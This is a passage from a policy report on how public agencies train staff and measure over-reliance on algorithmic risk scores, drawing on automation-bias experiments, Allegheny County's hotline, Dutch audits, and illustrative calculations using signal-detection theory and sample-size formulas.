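| **8. Authority.** The supervisor may leave a high-scoring case closed without anyone's approval. Reopening one requires evidence from the file, and the score doesn't count as evidence. | *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* offers a hint, from 41 referrals, that an approval rule encourages people to follow wrong flags. |
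| **9. Protection.** The office sets no target for agreement or overrides. It will defend anyone who made the required checks, even if the decision proves wrong. | Allegheny staff felt pressure to agree, and Albright's results suggest that protection from blame changes decisions. This promise is untested. |
| **10. Records.** The software stores the score exactly as displayed, the data behind it, the first judgement, the final decision and the reasons. | Allegheny County and the researchers could not reproduce the fault afterwards. |
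| **11. Faults.** Staff report a suspected fault to a named person the same day and receive an answer within five working days. If the fault could affect other cases, the office stops using the score until someone has fixed it. | Some Allegheny staff gave up reporting after unhelpful replies. The deadlines are untested. |

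## Training staff on the risks of the tool

A supervisor who has read the model instruction knows that an outdated record is a good reason to disregard a score, but may still overlook one when tired. Agencies try to prevent this with training, but they use that word for very different activities. *Awareness lessons* cover algorithms in general, including the danger of trusting them too much. *Tool instruction* explains what one particular score predicts, which data it uses and where it tends to go wrong. In *practice with wrong scores*, staff decide cases in which the score is sometimes misleading and then learn the right answer.

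The most encouraging results come from practice, although the people who produced them were engineering students looking after a simulated spacecraft.

### What agencies teach

Amsterdam's workshop on the opportunities and risks of algorithms was an awareness lesson. In *Blauwdruk AI-geletterdheidsprogramma*, a template for AI-literacy programmes, the Dutch central government has since advised public bodies that one-off training on "opportunities and risks" is not enough (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025).

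One recommended approach is a permanent training programme. The organisation lists its AI systems and the people who use, approve, buy or supervise them, and finds out what each group already knows. It then sets learning goals for each group and chooses suitable methods, such as online lessons, workshops or practical cases. Later it repeats a shorter version of the first assessment, and it updates the lessons when a system or someone's role changes.

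This is a sensible way to organise training, but an agency could follow every step without finding out whether its staff catch wrong scores. The template suggests a self-assessment for the first measurement, but a caseworker who feels sure they understand a score may still follow it when it is wrong. It also recommends realistic cases but doesn't specify that some should show the system making a mistake. The template dates from August 2025. The EU has since weakened the duty on AI literacy, so Dutch agencies now have less legal reason to train staff this way.

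Few organisations seem to check the results of their training. In April 2025 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) asked organisations how they were handling AI literacy. Only a small share of those that replied were monitoring their progress, according to its report *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025). The authority assumed that many respondents were ahead of other organisations, so the typical organisation was probably doing less.

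Allegheny County trained its hotline staff on its child-protection risk score before introducing it in 2016. Call screeners, including those who screened only occasionally, and their managers attended a three-hour session, according to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. The session covered what risk modelling is, how the developers had built the model and how well it predicted. Cheng and Chouldechova mention no practice cases and no discussion of where the model tended to fail.

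A course like that could make staff more willing to follow the score, because it explains how good the model is but leaves them to discover its faults. The course also had little lasting effect, since most of the hotline staff Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed knew very little about how the tool worked.

### Why awareness is not enough

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews research on people who work with automated aids. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which they found in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. They also found that complacency, which means checking an automated system too little, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not cure it.

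The review concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias altogether. Training could still reduce over-reliance a good deal, and Manzey's own experiments suggest that some training does. Training may therefore be useful, but agencies should not assume that it makes staff immune to the bias.

Awareness alone worked poorly, though, in both the flight-simulator and the cell-image experiments. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) casts even more doubt on awareness lessons. Participants in its online study followed a wrong recommendation from a machine-learning system, although most people could do the task correctly without it. They had also been shown that the system's confidence in its answer was very low, and they had the expertise to understand this. An awareness lesson tries to give people roughly the knowledge that these participants already had. However, the scenarios had no real consequences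 and the researchers couldn't ensure that everyone paid attention, so the result may exaggerate how careless people are at work.

A good lesson on the tool's risks takes much longer than a warning but may achieve more. New staff need to know that developers build scores from old cases and that a model can repeat old mistakes, or the rest of their training won't make sense. Half an hour of online training is probably enough to teach this, but the agency shouldn't count it as a safeguard against wrong scores.

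### Teaching the weaknesses of one score

Training on the tool has to start with what the score predicts, because staff often can't connect the prediction to their decision. In Larimer County, Zytek and colleagues found some confusion about how to use a score that predicted the likelihood of removal within two years to decide whether to investigate now. All three teams they observed had reservations about using the model for decisions, and there was concern that it might stop people from thinking critically.

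Allegheny's screeners had the same difficulty. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how researchers asked the county's staff to help design training materials and to say what they needed to learn. This is a good idea in any agency, because developers tend to explain how they built the model, while a screener wants to know what to do with a score of 17 when a caller reports a small child alone in a flat. Trainers can answer that question only if the work instruction covers it.

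Training should next cover the cases where this score is often wrong, because a specific warning helped in the apartment-price experiments. *Misplaced Trust* also recommends giving people selected, relevant information about a system rather than more information. A trainer in a benefits office can therefore skip the lecture on decision trees and spend the time on two or three kinds of file that the model tends to score wrongly.

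An analyst can find these in the office's own records. In the benefits office described earlier, the model selects 60 applications a month, and 36 of them do not justify an investigation. Over a year, that is 432 wrong selections and 288 right ones. Suppose 130 of the wrong selections and 29 of the right ones involve a recent separation. Then about 82% of the selected applicants who recently separated don't need investigating, compared with 60% of all selected applicants. Staff who know this have a reason to check the file for a separation.

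Comparing the wrong selections with the right ones is essential. If separations were equally common in both groups, a warning about them would sound just as useful but would not help staff tell a right score from a wrong one.

### Practice with an aid that fails

A caseworker who knows that a score is often wrong after a separation may still miss the separation on page 23. Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied whether people check more carefully once they have seen an automated aid fail. Their participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a valve stuck or a sensor broke, the aid announced the fault and gave a diagnosis.

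Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for only ten seconds. At the same time, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. This is closer to casework than many laboratory tasks in that checking the evidence takes effort and other work competes for attention.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), the experimenters warned all participants that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it failed to announce two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how many faults they had found. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. Near the end, it missed two faults and gave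 one false diagnosis.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The results cover only 23 students, but practice made a large difference at the first missed fault. By the second, the group that had received only a warning had nearly caught up. A single real failure seems to have taught them about as much as the training taught the others. In a benefits office or at a child-protection hotline, that first failure affects a real person, which is a good reason to let staff experience one in training first.

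The practice did not, however, make people less likely to follow a false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the gauges more often while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the kind of mistake they had seen.

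For an agency, a false diagnosis corresponds to a high score on an honest application, and a missed fault to a low score on a fraudulent one. Trainers will probably choose wrong high scores for practice because those errors lead to complaints. Staff who practise only on them may keep trusting low scores. In a child-protection service, screeners trained this way would have no practice with the error the service fears most, a low score for a child in danger.

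### How long the effect lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment in the same simulator, with sessions of up to two hours. The 88 engineering students worked with an aid that gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, and half of them had also received one at the start. Two of the 44 students who had received the earlier false diagnosis followed the wrong advice at the end (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't (20.4%).

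That is a big reduction, and here the early failure did make people better at rejecting false diagnoses. But only 11 people made the error at all, and the result looks weaker when the two session lengths are separated:

| Correct diagnoses just before the final, false one | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

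Almost all of the benefit came from the short sessions. Groups of 22 are too small to show that the effect wears off, and another result suggests that it persists. In the long sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not shrink over the two hours. But two hours is too short to tell us much about whether training would still help a caseworker who meets a wrong score seven months later.

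Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why the 11 students went wrong. Six had not looked at all the information needed to expose the false diagnosis. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have taken in little or none of it. Telling staff to open every document would therefore not be enough. A caseworker can open the payslips and glance at the total without comparing it with the income the applicant declared.

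The students in this experiment could all do the job before they used the aid. They spent about four hours learning to find faults by themselves and had to pass a test on another day. The benefit of seeing the aid fail may depend on already having this skill. A new caseworker who can't yet judge a file unaided might learn from practice only that the score is sometimes wrong, not how to recognise when it is.

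### Whether years on the job do the same

If seeing failures makes people more careful, experienced staff might need less training. Cheng and Chouldechova tested a similar idea with 28,736 reports made to Allegheny County's hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after, with 16 junior screeners, who had started later and handled at least 300. The other 49 screeners were temporary or occasional staff.

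Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners did. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of about 1.1 percentage points for reports handled by junior screeners and about 0.8 for those handled by senior screeners. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that adds up to a rise of roughly 21 percentage points for junior screeners and 15 for senior screeners.

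This fits the idea that people who learned the job without a score depend on it less, but the temporary staff are an exception. Their decisions followed the score no more closely than the senior screeners' decisions did. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced people, which could explain part of the difference. The study can't show who made better decisions, because there was no reliable record of which children had been in danger.

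The software fault in Allegheny allowed a more direct test of whether experience helps people notice wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova looked at 12,981 reports in which screeners could depart from the score without a supervisor's approval. Reports whose displayed score was too low were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports with the same score displayed correctly. Experience made no visible difference, as the figure was nearly the same for senior, junior and temporary staff.

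When the displayed score was too high, making a family look more dangerous than the records suggested, staff in all three groups investigated about as often as when the same score was correct. They seem to have compensated only for scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may prefer to err on the side of investigating. In a benefits office, scores that are too high send honest applicants to investigators, and the office can't assume that long-serving staff will catch these errors without training.

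Experience doesn't help more, possibly because casework provides so little feedback. A screener who closes a report may never hear about the family again. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they know little about its performance. Participants' reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. A screener can therefore use a score for years and learn mainly how often it matches their own judgement.

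Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve the knowledge of people who worked without the tool. For example, recruits could decide their first hundred cases with no score on the screen, as the Berlin students did with their faults, and a senior colleague could review those decisions. It is uncertain how well this would work in an agency, but it would require little beyond the colleague's time.

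### Training people to reject right scores

Practice with wrong scores could also make staff too reluctant to use the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova cite research from 2015 in which people became less willing to use an algorithm's predictions after seeing it make mistakes. A follow-up study found that people were more willing to use the predictions if they could adjust them even slightly.

In the long sessions of the spacecraft experiments, students who met a false diagnosis at the start trusted the aid less afterwards. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but it never reached the level of students who hadn't seen it fail. This did little harm in the simulator, because the wary students checked slightly more and took no longer overall. But a caseworker who starts to doubt every score may have to reread files or telephone schools, and may begin to override correct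 scores to be safe.

A course that covers only the tool's worst mistakes might make staff wary of the score, just as the childcare benefits scandal may have made Dutch civil servants wary of algorithms. Trainers therefore also need cases in which the score was right and the caseworker's first impression was wrong. Without them, staff can't learn the difference between checking a score and dismissing it.

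In child protection, a practice case may also have no right answer. If a child is removed from home eighteen months after the first report, that doesn't prove the team should have investigated it, and a child who was never removed may have been unsafe. The trainer can still give useful feedback on whether a screener found the important facts, such as a relative missing from the model's data, and gave a sound reason for following or rejecting the score. Feedback is somewhat easier to give in benefits offices, where an investigation usually establishes whether there was hidden income.

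### A half-day session for a benefits agency

Suppose six offices of a benefits agency use the arrangement described earlier. Investigators never see a score, so only the supervisors and their deputies, 12 people in all, need to practise with scores. An agency that shows scores to ordinary caseworkers could train them the same way.

To prepare the training session, an analyst collects closed files with a known outcome. Two experienced colleagues read each file without its score, and the analyst drops any file where they disagree with each other or with the recorded outcome. This is because subjective labels for past cases caused trouble in Amsterdam. The analyst then shortens each remaining file to about six pages and keeps the decisive document off the first page. Real files are longer, so staff will probably do better in the session than at work.

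The final set has 20 files, and in five of them the score points the wrong way:

| Score | Files | Score is right | Score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 3 justify an investigation | 4 don't |
| Low | 13 | 12 don't justify an investigation | 1 does |

These proportions are close to those in the invented office, where about 60% of the applications the model selects need no investigation and about 5% of the randomly drawn ones do need it. A realistic mix should make staff less likely to overestimate how often the score fails, though this has not been tested. The mix has to include both kinds of error because the Berlin students became careful only about the kind they had seen. One misleading low score may be enough, since students were much better at detecting the next fault after missing one. But that finding comes from a handful of students, so an agency that worries most about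 missed cases could add a second misleading low score.

In the first half hour, the trainer explains what the score predicts, how often high and low scores turn out to be wrong, and which two or three kinds of file the model often scores wrongly. This instruction responds to the confusion that researchers found among staff in Larimer and Allegheny, and draws on the apartment experiment in which a specific warning worked. The trainer says that some of the practice scores are wrong, but not how many, so that staff can't tell when they have found them all.

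The 20 files take three hours, at nine minutes each. A supervisor reads each file, writes down whether it justifies an investigation and names the document that decided it. They open the score only after this, and then make a final decision. This order is based on the experiments in which lay people judged better before they saw wrong advice. At least one of the first three files has a misleading high score, because the students in the 2010 experiment saw their false diagnosis at the start.

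The trainer gives feedback immediately after every file, whether the score was right or wrong, and points to the page that determined the answer. Lu and Yin's results support giving feedback, because people without it judge a model by how often it agrees with them. The Berlin experimenters did not give feedback after every file, so the exact timing is a guess.

The written first judgement also lets the trainer see how a supervisor went wrong. One who never opened the decisive document needs to check more thoroughly. One who opened it but missed its meaning may need help with reading payslips or tenancy records. One who understood it but changed their mind after seeing the score needs to be told, preferably by a manager, that they may disagree with the score. The session lasts four hours, including a 15-minute break and 15 minutes of discussion at the end.

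Three months later, the agency tests everyone on 20 new files with the same mix and gives no feedback until the end. The interval is arbitrary, since the spacecraft experiments lasted only hours. For comparison, the agency draws lots and trains only six of the 12 at first. The other six take the test untrained and attend the session afterwards.

Each group of six then makes 30 decisions on files with wrong scores and 90 on files with right ones. The results might look like this:

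| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong score | 15 of 30 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Rejected a right score | 9 of 90 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 96 of 120 (80%) | 93 of 120 (77.5%) |

The trained group did better on the measure in the first row but made slightly more mistakes overall. With six people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, so an agency should combine the results of several rounds before drawing conclusions. If the pattern continues, the trainer should spend more of the three hours on files in which the score was right and the supervisor's first judgement was wrong.

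## Checking whether staff defer too much

The test at the end of that training session shows whether staff defer too much because the analyst chose files with a known outcome. In daily work, an agency usually doesn't know which scores are wrong. It does know how often caseworkers agree with the score, but that figure can be very misleading.

### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 cases using a score that is right in 800 of them. Each case has only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong score gives the right decision. Each office follows the score in 940 cases and overrides it in 60.

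| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overridden | 50 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Right scores overridden | 10 of 800 | 50 of 800 |
| Agreement rate | 94% | 94% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 95% |
| Under-reliance | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 76% |

The agreement rate does not show the difference between Office A and Office B. The score is right 80% of the time. Staff in Office A are right more often than that, while staff in Office B are right less often and would do better if they followed every score without opening a file.

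As with the Polish profiles, staff can't have caught more wrong scores than the total number of scores they overrode. If 200 scores were wrong and staff overrode 60 scores, they followed at least 140 wrong ones, so over-reliance was at least 70%.

This limit can be informative when a tool is often wrong. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, interviewed staff at 11 Dutch public bodies about the tools they use to select cases. One body wanted its tool to be no more than 50% effective, because a higher figure would probably mean the tool was focusing too narrowly on certain groups. If "effective" means that a selected file contains a problem, at least half of the selections would be wrong. Officials who agreed with 95% of all selections would then be following at least 90%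 of the wrong ones.

### Telling wrong scores from right ones

Staff can catch more wrong scores by getting better at recognising them or simply by overriding scores more often. *Signal-detection theory*, a standard method in psychology, separates these two changes. Markus Langer and colleagues have applied it to human oversight, treating a wrong or unfair output as the signal that the overseer has to detect.

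The calculation uses *H*, the share of wrong scores that staff override, and *F*, the share of right scores that they override. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Reluctance to override: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means staff override right and wrong scores equally often. A higher c means they need more reason for doubt before they override a score.

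| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| Reluctance (c) | 1.46 | 1.59 |

The two offices are almost equally reluctant to override scores, but Office A's staff can recognise many of the wrong ones, while Office B's staff do slightly worse than chance at this.

This affects what managers should do about over-reliance. Suppose they urge staff in both offices to be more sceptical until each office overrides half of its wrong scores, without any change in sensitivity. Office A would also override 47 right scores, but its accuracy would still rise slightly to 85%. Office B would override about 435 right scores, and its accuracy would fall to about 47%.

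A general warning or a target for overrides probably mainly changes how reluctant staff are to override a score. Sensitivity depends more on what staff know and can check, for example through a link to the original record or a list of the kinds of file the model often scores wrongly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly treats access to the knowledge needed for an informed decision as one condition of effective oversight.

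The invented training results from the previous section look less impressive by these measures. Trained supervisors followed 30% of wrong scores instead of 50%, but their sensitivity hardly changed, rising from 1.28 to 1.37. Their reluctance fell from 0.64 to 0.16, so the course had mainly made them more willing to override scores.

The method assumes that staff's doubts about correct scores and their doubts about incorrect ones follow normal curves with the same spread, which may not be true. Estimates are also unstable when they are based on only a few overrides. An agency can avoid both problems by reporting over-reliance and under-reliance side by side, with the number of cases used to measure each.

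### The outcomes an agency never sees

All of these measures require knowing which scores were wrong. In many cases nobody knows, because an agency usually finds out only if it investigates the case.

| Score | Caseworker's decision | Does the agency learn whether the score was right? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Investigates | Usually |
| High | Closes the case | Rarely |
| Low | Investigates | Usually |
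| Low | Closes the case | Rarely |

Suppose an office flags 100 applications. Caseworkers close 30 without an investigation. They investigate the other 70 and find nothing wrong in 30 of those.

The office knows that its staff followed 30 wrong flags, but not how many flags were wrong in total. If all 30 closed applications were honest, there were 60 wrong flags and over-reliance was 50%. If none were honest, there were 30 wrong flags and over-reliance was 100%.

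Low scores are a bigger problem, because there are far more of them and staff close most of the cases.

Workload also affects which outcomes are missing. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, whether a selected file gets checked often depends on other considerations, such as capacity. If an agency counts files that nobody opened for lack of time as overrides, its staff will look more independent than they are.

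Even an investigation may not establish whether a score was right, as Amsterdam's subjective labels showed. In child protection, an investigation can lead to the removal from home that the score was supposed to predict, so following a high score may help make it look right.

### Checking cases at random

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the cases that staff closed. In the example above, the office could pick ten of the 30 closed applications at random. If eight turn out to be honest, the best estimate is that 24 of the 30 were, which puts over-reliance at 30 of 54, or 56%. With only ten files, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 67%, but that range is much more useful than 50% to 100%.

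The office also needs a sample of low-scoring cases. The benefits office described earlier examines 20 randomly chosen applications a month. If 12 of the year's 240 justify an investigation, the sample's rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8.5%. Across all the applications that neither the model selected nor caseworkers referred, that means about 700 to 2,000 missed problems a year.

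Some Dutch agencies already add random files. At one agency, officials told Drouen and colleagues that random checks were a necessary precaution against bias, though neither pragmatic nor efficient. They worried that if a good risk profile showed staff only offenders, staff would conclude that people are inclined to break the rules.

Another agency adds random clients to a list for extra support, and its advisers don't see the scores or which clients were added at random. This is an easier case because the agency offers the randomly chosen clients help instead of checking them.

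These two agencies used random files to keep staff open-minded or to prevent discrimination, and the interviews include no figures on whether this worked. An agency that also wants to measure over-reliance has to record the caseworker's decision before anyone learns whether the file was randomly selected.

### Blind second review

In a *blind second review*, another official decides the same file without seeing the score or the first decision. Suppose caseworkers who saw a high score investigated 80 of 100 applications, while blind reviewers would have investigated 60 of them. If both groups are equally experienced, the difference of 20 is a rough estimate of how much the score influenced the decisions.

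That influence isn't necessarily over-reliance, because the score may have helped the first group find real problems that the reviewers missed. An agency therefore has to investigate some of the files on which the first official and the reviewer disagree. It also has to investigate some on which they agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

Two officials often judge the same file differently even when neither has seen a score. The agency should have two reviewers judge some files separately, without seeing the score, to find out how much officials normally disagree. Otherwise, it may mistake ordinary differences of opinion for the influence of the score.

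In many agencies, a second official already checks decisions, a practice known in the Netherlands as the four-eyes principle. One person told Drouen and colleagues that assessors need a very high level of knowledge for this check to be meaningful. The check also isn't blind if the second official can see the score or the first official's decision, as in Smart Check's chain of officials.

The main drawback of blind review is the time it takes. Reviewing 50 files a month at half an hour each takes 25 hours, not counting the time spent investigating disagreements. Blind review is most useful in child protection, where an agency can't investigate a family just to check a score.

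### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a test case with a known answer, placed among real cases. Trainers can teach with them, but their purpose here is to measure what staff do during regular work.

An analyst takes an old file with a well-established outcome, changes the names and details, and attaches a score that contradicts that outcome. The file has to contain evidence that the score is wrong, so that a caseworker has a fair chance of catching the mistake. The analyst also includes files with correct scores. Without them, staff who reject every score would appear perfect.

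If caseworkers follow the score in 30 of 50 seeded test cases with wrong scores, the over-reliance rate on those cases is 60%. The plausible range is about 46% to 72%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a serious problem from a minor one but not to rank individual caseworkers. Publishing results by name would also give staff a reason to look for test cases when they should be reading real ones.

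Seeded cases avoid the problem of missing outcomes, but they have several costs:

- Staff spend time on invented applicants while real ones wait. A child-protection hotline should use test files in a scheduled session, not place invented emergencies in the live queue.
- The agency must stop each test before it produces a letter, a payment or an entry in a register that other officials use.
- Staff may recognise an invented file, for example because the applicant has no correspondence, and read it more carefully than usual.

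An agency should tell staff that it uses seeded cases but not which ones they are. Secret testing could damage trust if staff discovered it. Announcing the tests may make caseworkers more careful, which is welcome, but it means the results no longer show how caseworkers worked before the announcement.

Nobody should put a false score on a real person's case to test whether staff defer to it. A database fault in Allegheny County put false scores on real cases, and children's safety depended on whether the screeners noticed.

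### Override logs by team and by group of citizens

An override log takes less work, because the model instruction already requires the software to store each score, decision and reason. The agency can then compare teams. If all teams get similar cases, but one overrides 1% of flags and the others about 8%, managers should read some of the first team's files to check for over-reliance, which the low rate alone doesn't prove.

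Comparing override rates between groups of citizens can reveal selective adherence. Suppose an office flags 200 applicants with a migration background and 200 without one, and caseworkers override 30 flags in the first group and 60 in the second. The caseworkers may be applying a stereotype, or the model may be wrong more often about applicants without a migration background.

Outcomes from a random sample can help the agency decide between these explanations. If about 80 flags are wrong in each group, caseworkers followed at least 50 of the 80 (63%) in the first group and at least 20 of the 80 (25%) in the second. These are lower limits because caseworkers may also have overridden some correct flags, so the agency needs to count the wrong flags they overrode in each group before comparing the two.

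*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes comparing groups part of the overseer's task. In its example of a system that evaluates job applicants, the overseer checks individual results, the system's performance across groups, and whether it discriminates. According to the framework, the overseer may miss problems when there are many applicants and little time.

Agencies often don't hold the data they need for this comparison, or may not be allowed to use it. In 2025 the Dutch economic research institute CPB developed a tool that offers a way around this problem, working with Statistics Netherlands and UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits. The *Selectiviteitsscan* links UWV's selections to data on characteristics such as sex and migration background, without giving UWV access to the sensitive data.

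The Dutch interior ministry (BZK) notes in its *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* that the tool can also show inequalities caused by human selection. An agency could therefore use it to compare the model's selections with those of its staff. The ministry is examining what would be needed to make the tool available throughout government.

Logs also carry a privacy risk. Bagchi argues that agencies need to keep an algorithm's output long enough to evaluate it and compare it with the earlier way of working. But if a list of people a model once flagged circulates, it can harm them, because others may treat the flag as fact. An agency can reduce this risk by storing the log separately from case files, limiting who can read it and setting a date for deletion.

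### Testing one safeguard

Once an agency can measure over-reliance, it can test whether a new work instruction or training course reduces it. Comparing results from before and after is not enough, because the model, the applicants or the staff may also have changed.

A better method is to choose half of the teams by lot, as in the training example, and give them the new instruction first. The agency should draw lots for whole teams, not individuals, because colleagues discuss cases and would pass the instruction on. An agency that can't introduce a measure everywhere at once loses little by choosing the order at random.

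Both groups then receive the same mix of seeded cases, and the agency compares their over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose it expects the instruction to reduce over-reliance from 60% to 45%. The number of wrong-score cases it needs in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The result is about 173 wrong-score cases per group. If the agency used ordinary cases and the score was wrong in one case in five, it would need about 865 cases per group and would have to know the outcome of every one.

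Smaller effects need far more cases. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes more than 1,500 wrong-score cases per group.

The formula also treats every decision as independent, but members of a team share a supervisor and habits. Ten decisions from one team therefore provide less information than ten from different teams. To correct for this, the agency multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of wrong-score cases per team and ρ measures how similar decisions within a team are. If ρ is 0.05, an assumed value, the requirements are as follows:

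| Teams per group | Wrong-score cases per team | Wrong-score cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 1,220 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 |
| 20 | 15 | 300 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 |

Adding teams helps much more than adding cases. With eight or fewer teams per group, no number of cases would be enough, because extra decisions from the same teams add less and less information.

The benefits agency with six offices therefore can't run this test alone. Its trial with 12 supervisors produced only 30 decisions per group in which the score was wrong, and repeating it with the same people would not solve the problem. It could run the trial jointly with several other agencies that use similar tools. A small agency can still measure its own over-reliance and correct obvious faults, as long as it doesn't present a difference between a few teams as proof that a safeguard works.

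### What auditors find

Audits of government algorithms suggest that agencies rarely check whether staff defer too much. *Risicobeheersing bij gebruik algoritmes moet beter* (2025), from Utrecht's court of audit (Rekenkamer Utrecht), summarises an audit the court published in December 2025. Utrecht lists 45 algorithms that could strongly affect residents, not all of them risk scores, and the auditors examined five of them closely.

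The city wants a person, never an algorithm, to make the decision, but the auditors found one algorithm with no human intervention. They also found that staff received too little training in managing the risks, and that the city didn't properly track whether departments made the improvements recommended in ethical reviews.

Departments have to take measures against risks and check whether those measures work, but they did not check consistently. According to the court's plain-language summary, Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025), departments mostly don't keep a good eye on whether the measures work. The city had also set no specific goals for its use of algorithms, so it had no indicators. The court recommended clear indicators, and over-reliance could be one of them for Utrecht's risk scores.

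Bagchi's study for Bits of Freedom, published a week before the Utrecht audit, found a similar gap. She asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their assessments of algorithms used to profile people or detect fraud in social services and enforcement. She could use documents from only four, covering 11 algorithms. The municipalities rarely evaluated effects on work processes and hardly ever tested whether an algorithm had achieved its goals.

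Groningen was a partial exception. Every year it reviews the algorithm it uses to find benefit recipients with too many assets. It reported that the algorithm had flagged 24% of the cases in which the city changed, paused or stopped a benefit. That figure measures the algorithm's contribution, but not how often caseworkers notice that a flag is wrong.

*Algoritmen in IJsselstein* (Vankan and de Moor, 2024), a study for the court of audit of a smaller municipality, found four simple algorithms and no policy on using them. The professionals involved still handled the algorithms with care. Practice can evidently be better or worse than the policy suggests, and an auditor who reads only the policy will miss the difference.

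National auditors have concentrated on the algorithms themselves. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) selected its algorithms using a risk analysis. According to the trade publication Computable, the auditors found that organisations weren't checking their algorithms for bias. The full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer), recommended checking for the effects of bias continuously, during both design and use. Such checks could reveal that a model wrongly flags one group more often, but not whether caseworkers correct those flags.

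The Eticas Foundation's audit of VioGén in Spain did examine what officers do with the result. It reported that they agreed with it 95% of the time, but this agreement rate has the same weakness as the figure for Offices A and B.

Drouen and colleagues found that many Dutch agencies assume there is no problem to measure. Many interviewees saw no link between the risk selection and the later assessment, because they believed that staff handle a selected file like any other. The researchers didn't test this belief. One more sceptical interviewee pointed out that human intervention can mean just initialling the computer's decision.

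The Dutch cabinet responded to the study in a June 2026 letter to parliament, Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The letter concludes that, in the practice studied, there was always meaningful human intervention between the risk selection and any decision. Its basis is the finding that an employee always handles the file before a decision. But an employee handles every file in Office B too, so this finding alone doesn't show that the intervention is meaningful.

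The ministry is more cautious in the annex to the same letter, where it agrees that further research is needed on how risk selection may affect the way staff handle files and reach decisions. After parliament adopted a motion on assessing citizens "blind" where possible, the government added a recommendation for such research to its guidance on algorithms. The ministry is starting its own studies of whether risk selection needs a specific legal basis and when agencies may use sensitive data to test for discrimination. It announces no study of the effect on staff and expects further insights to come from agencies sharing what they know.
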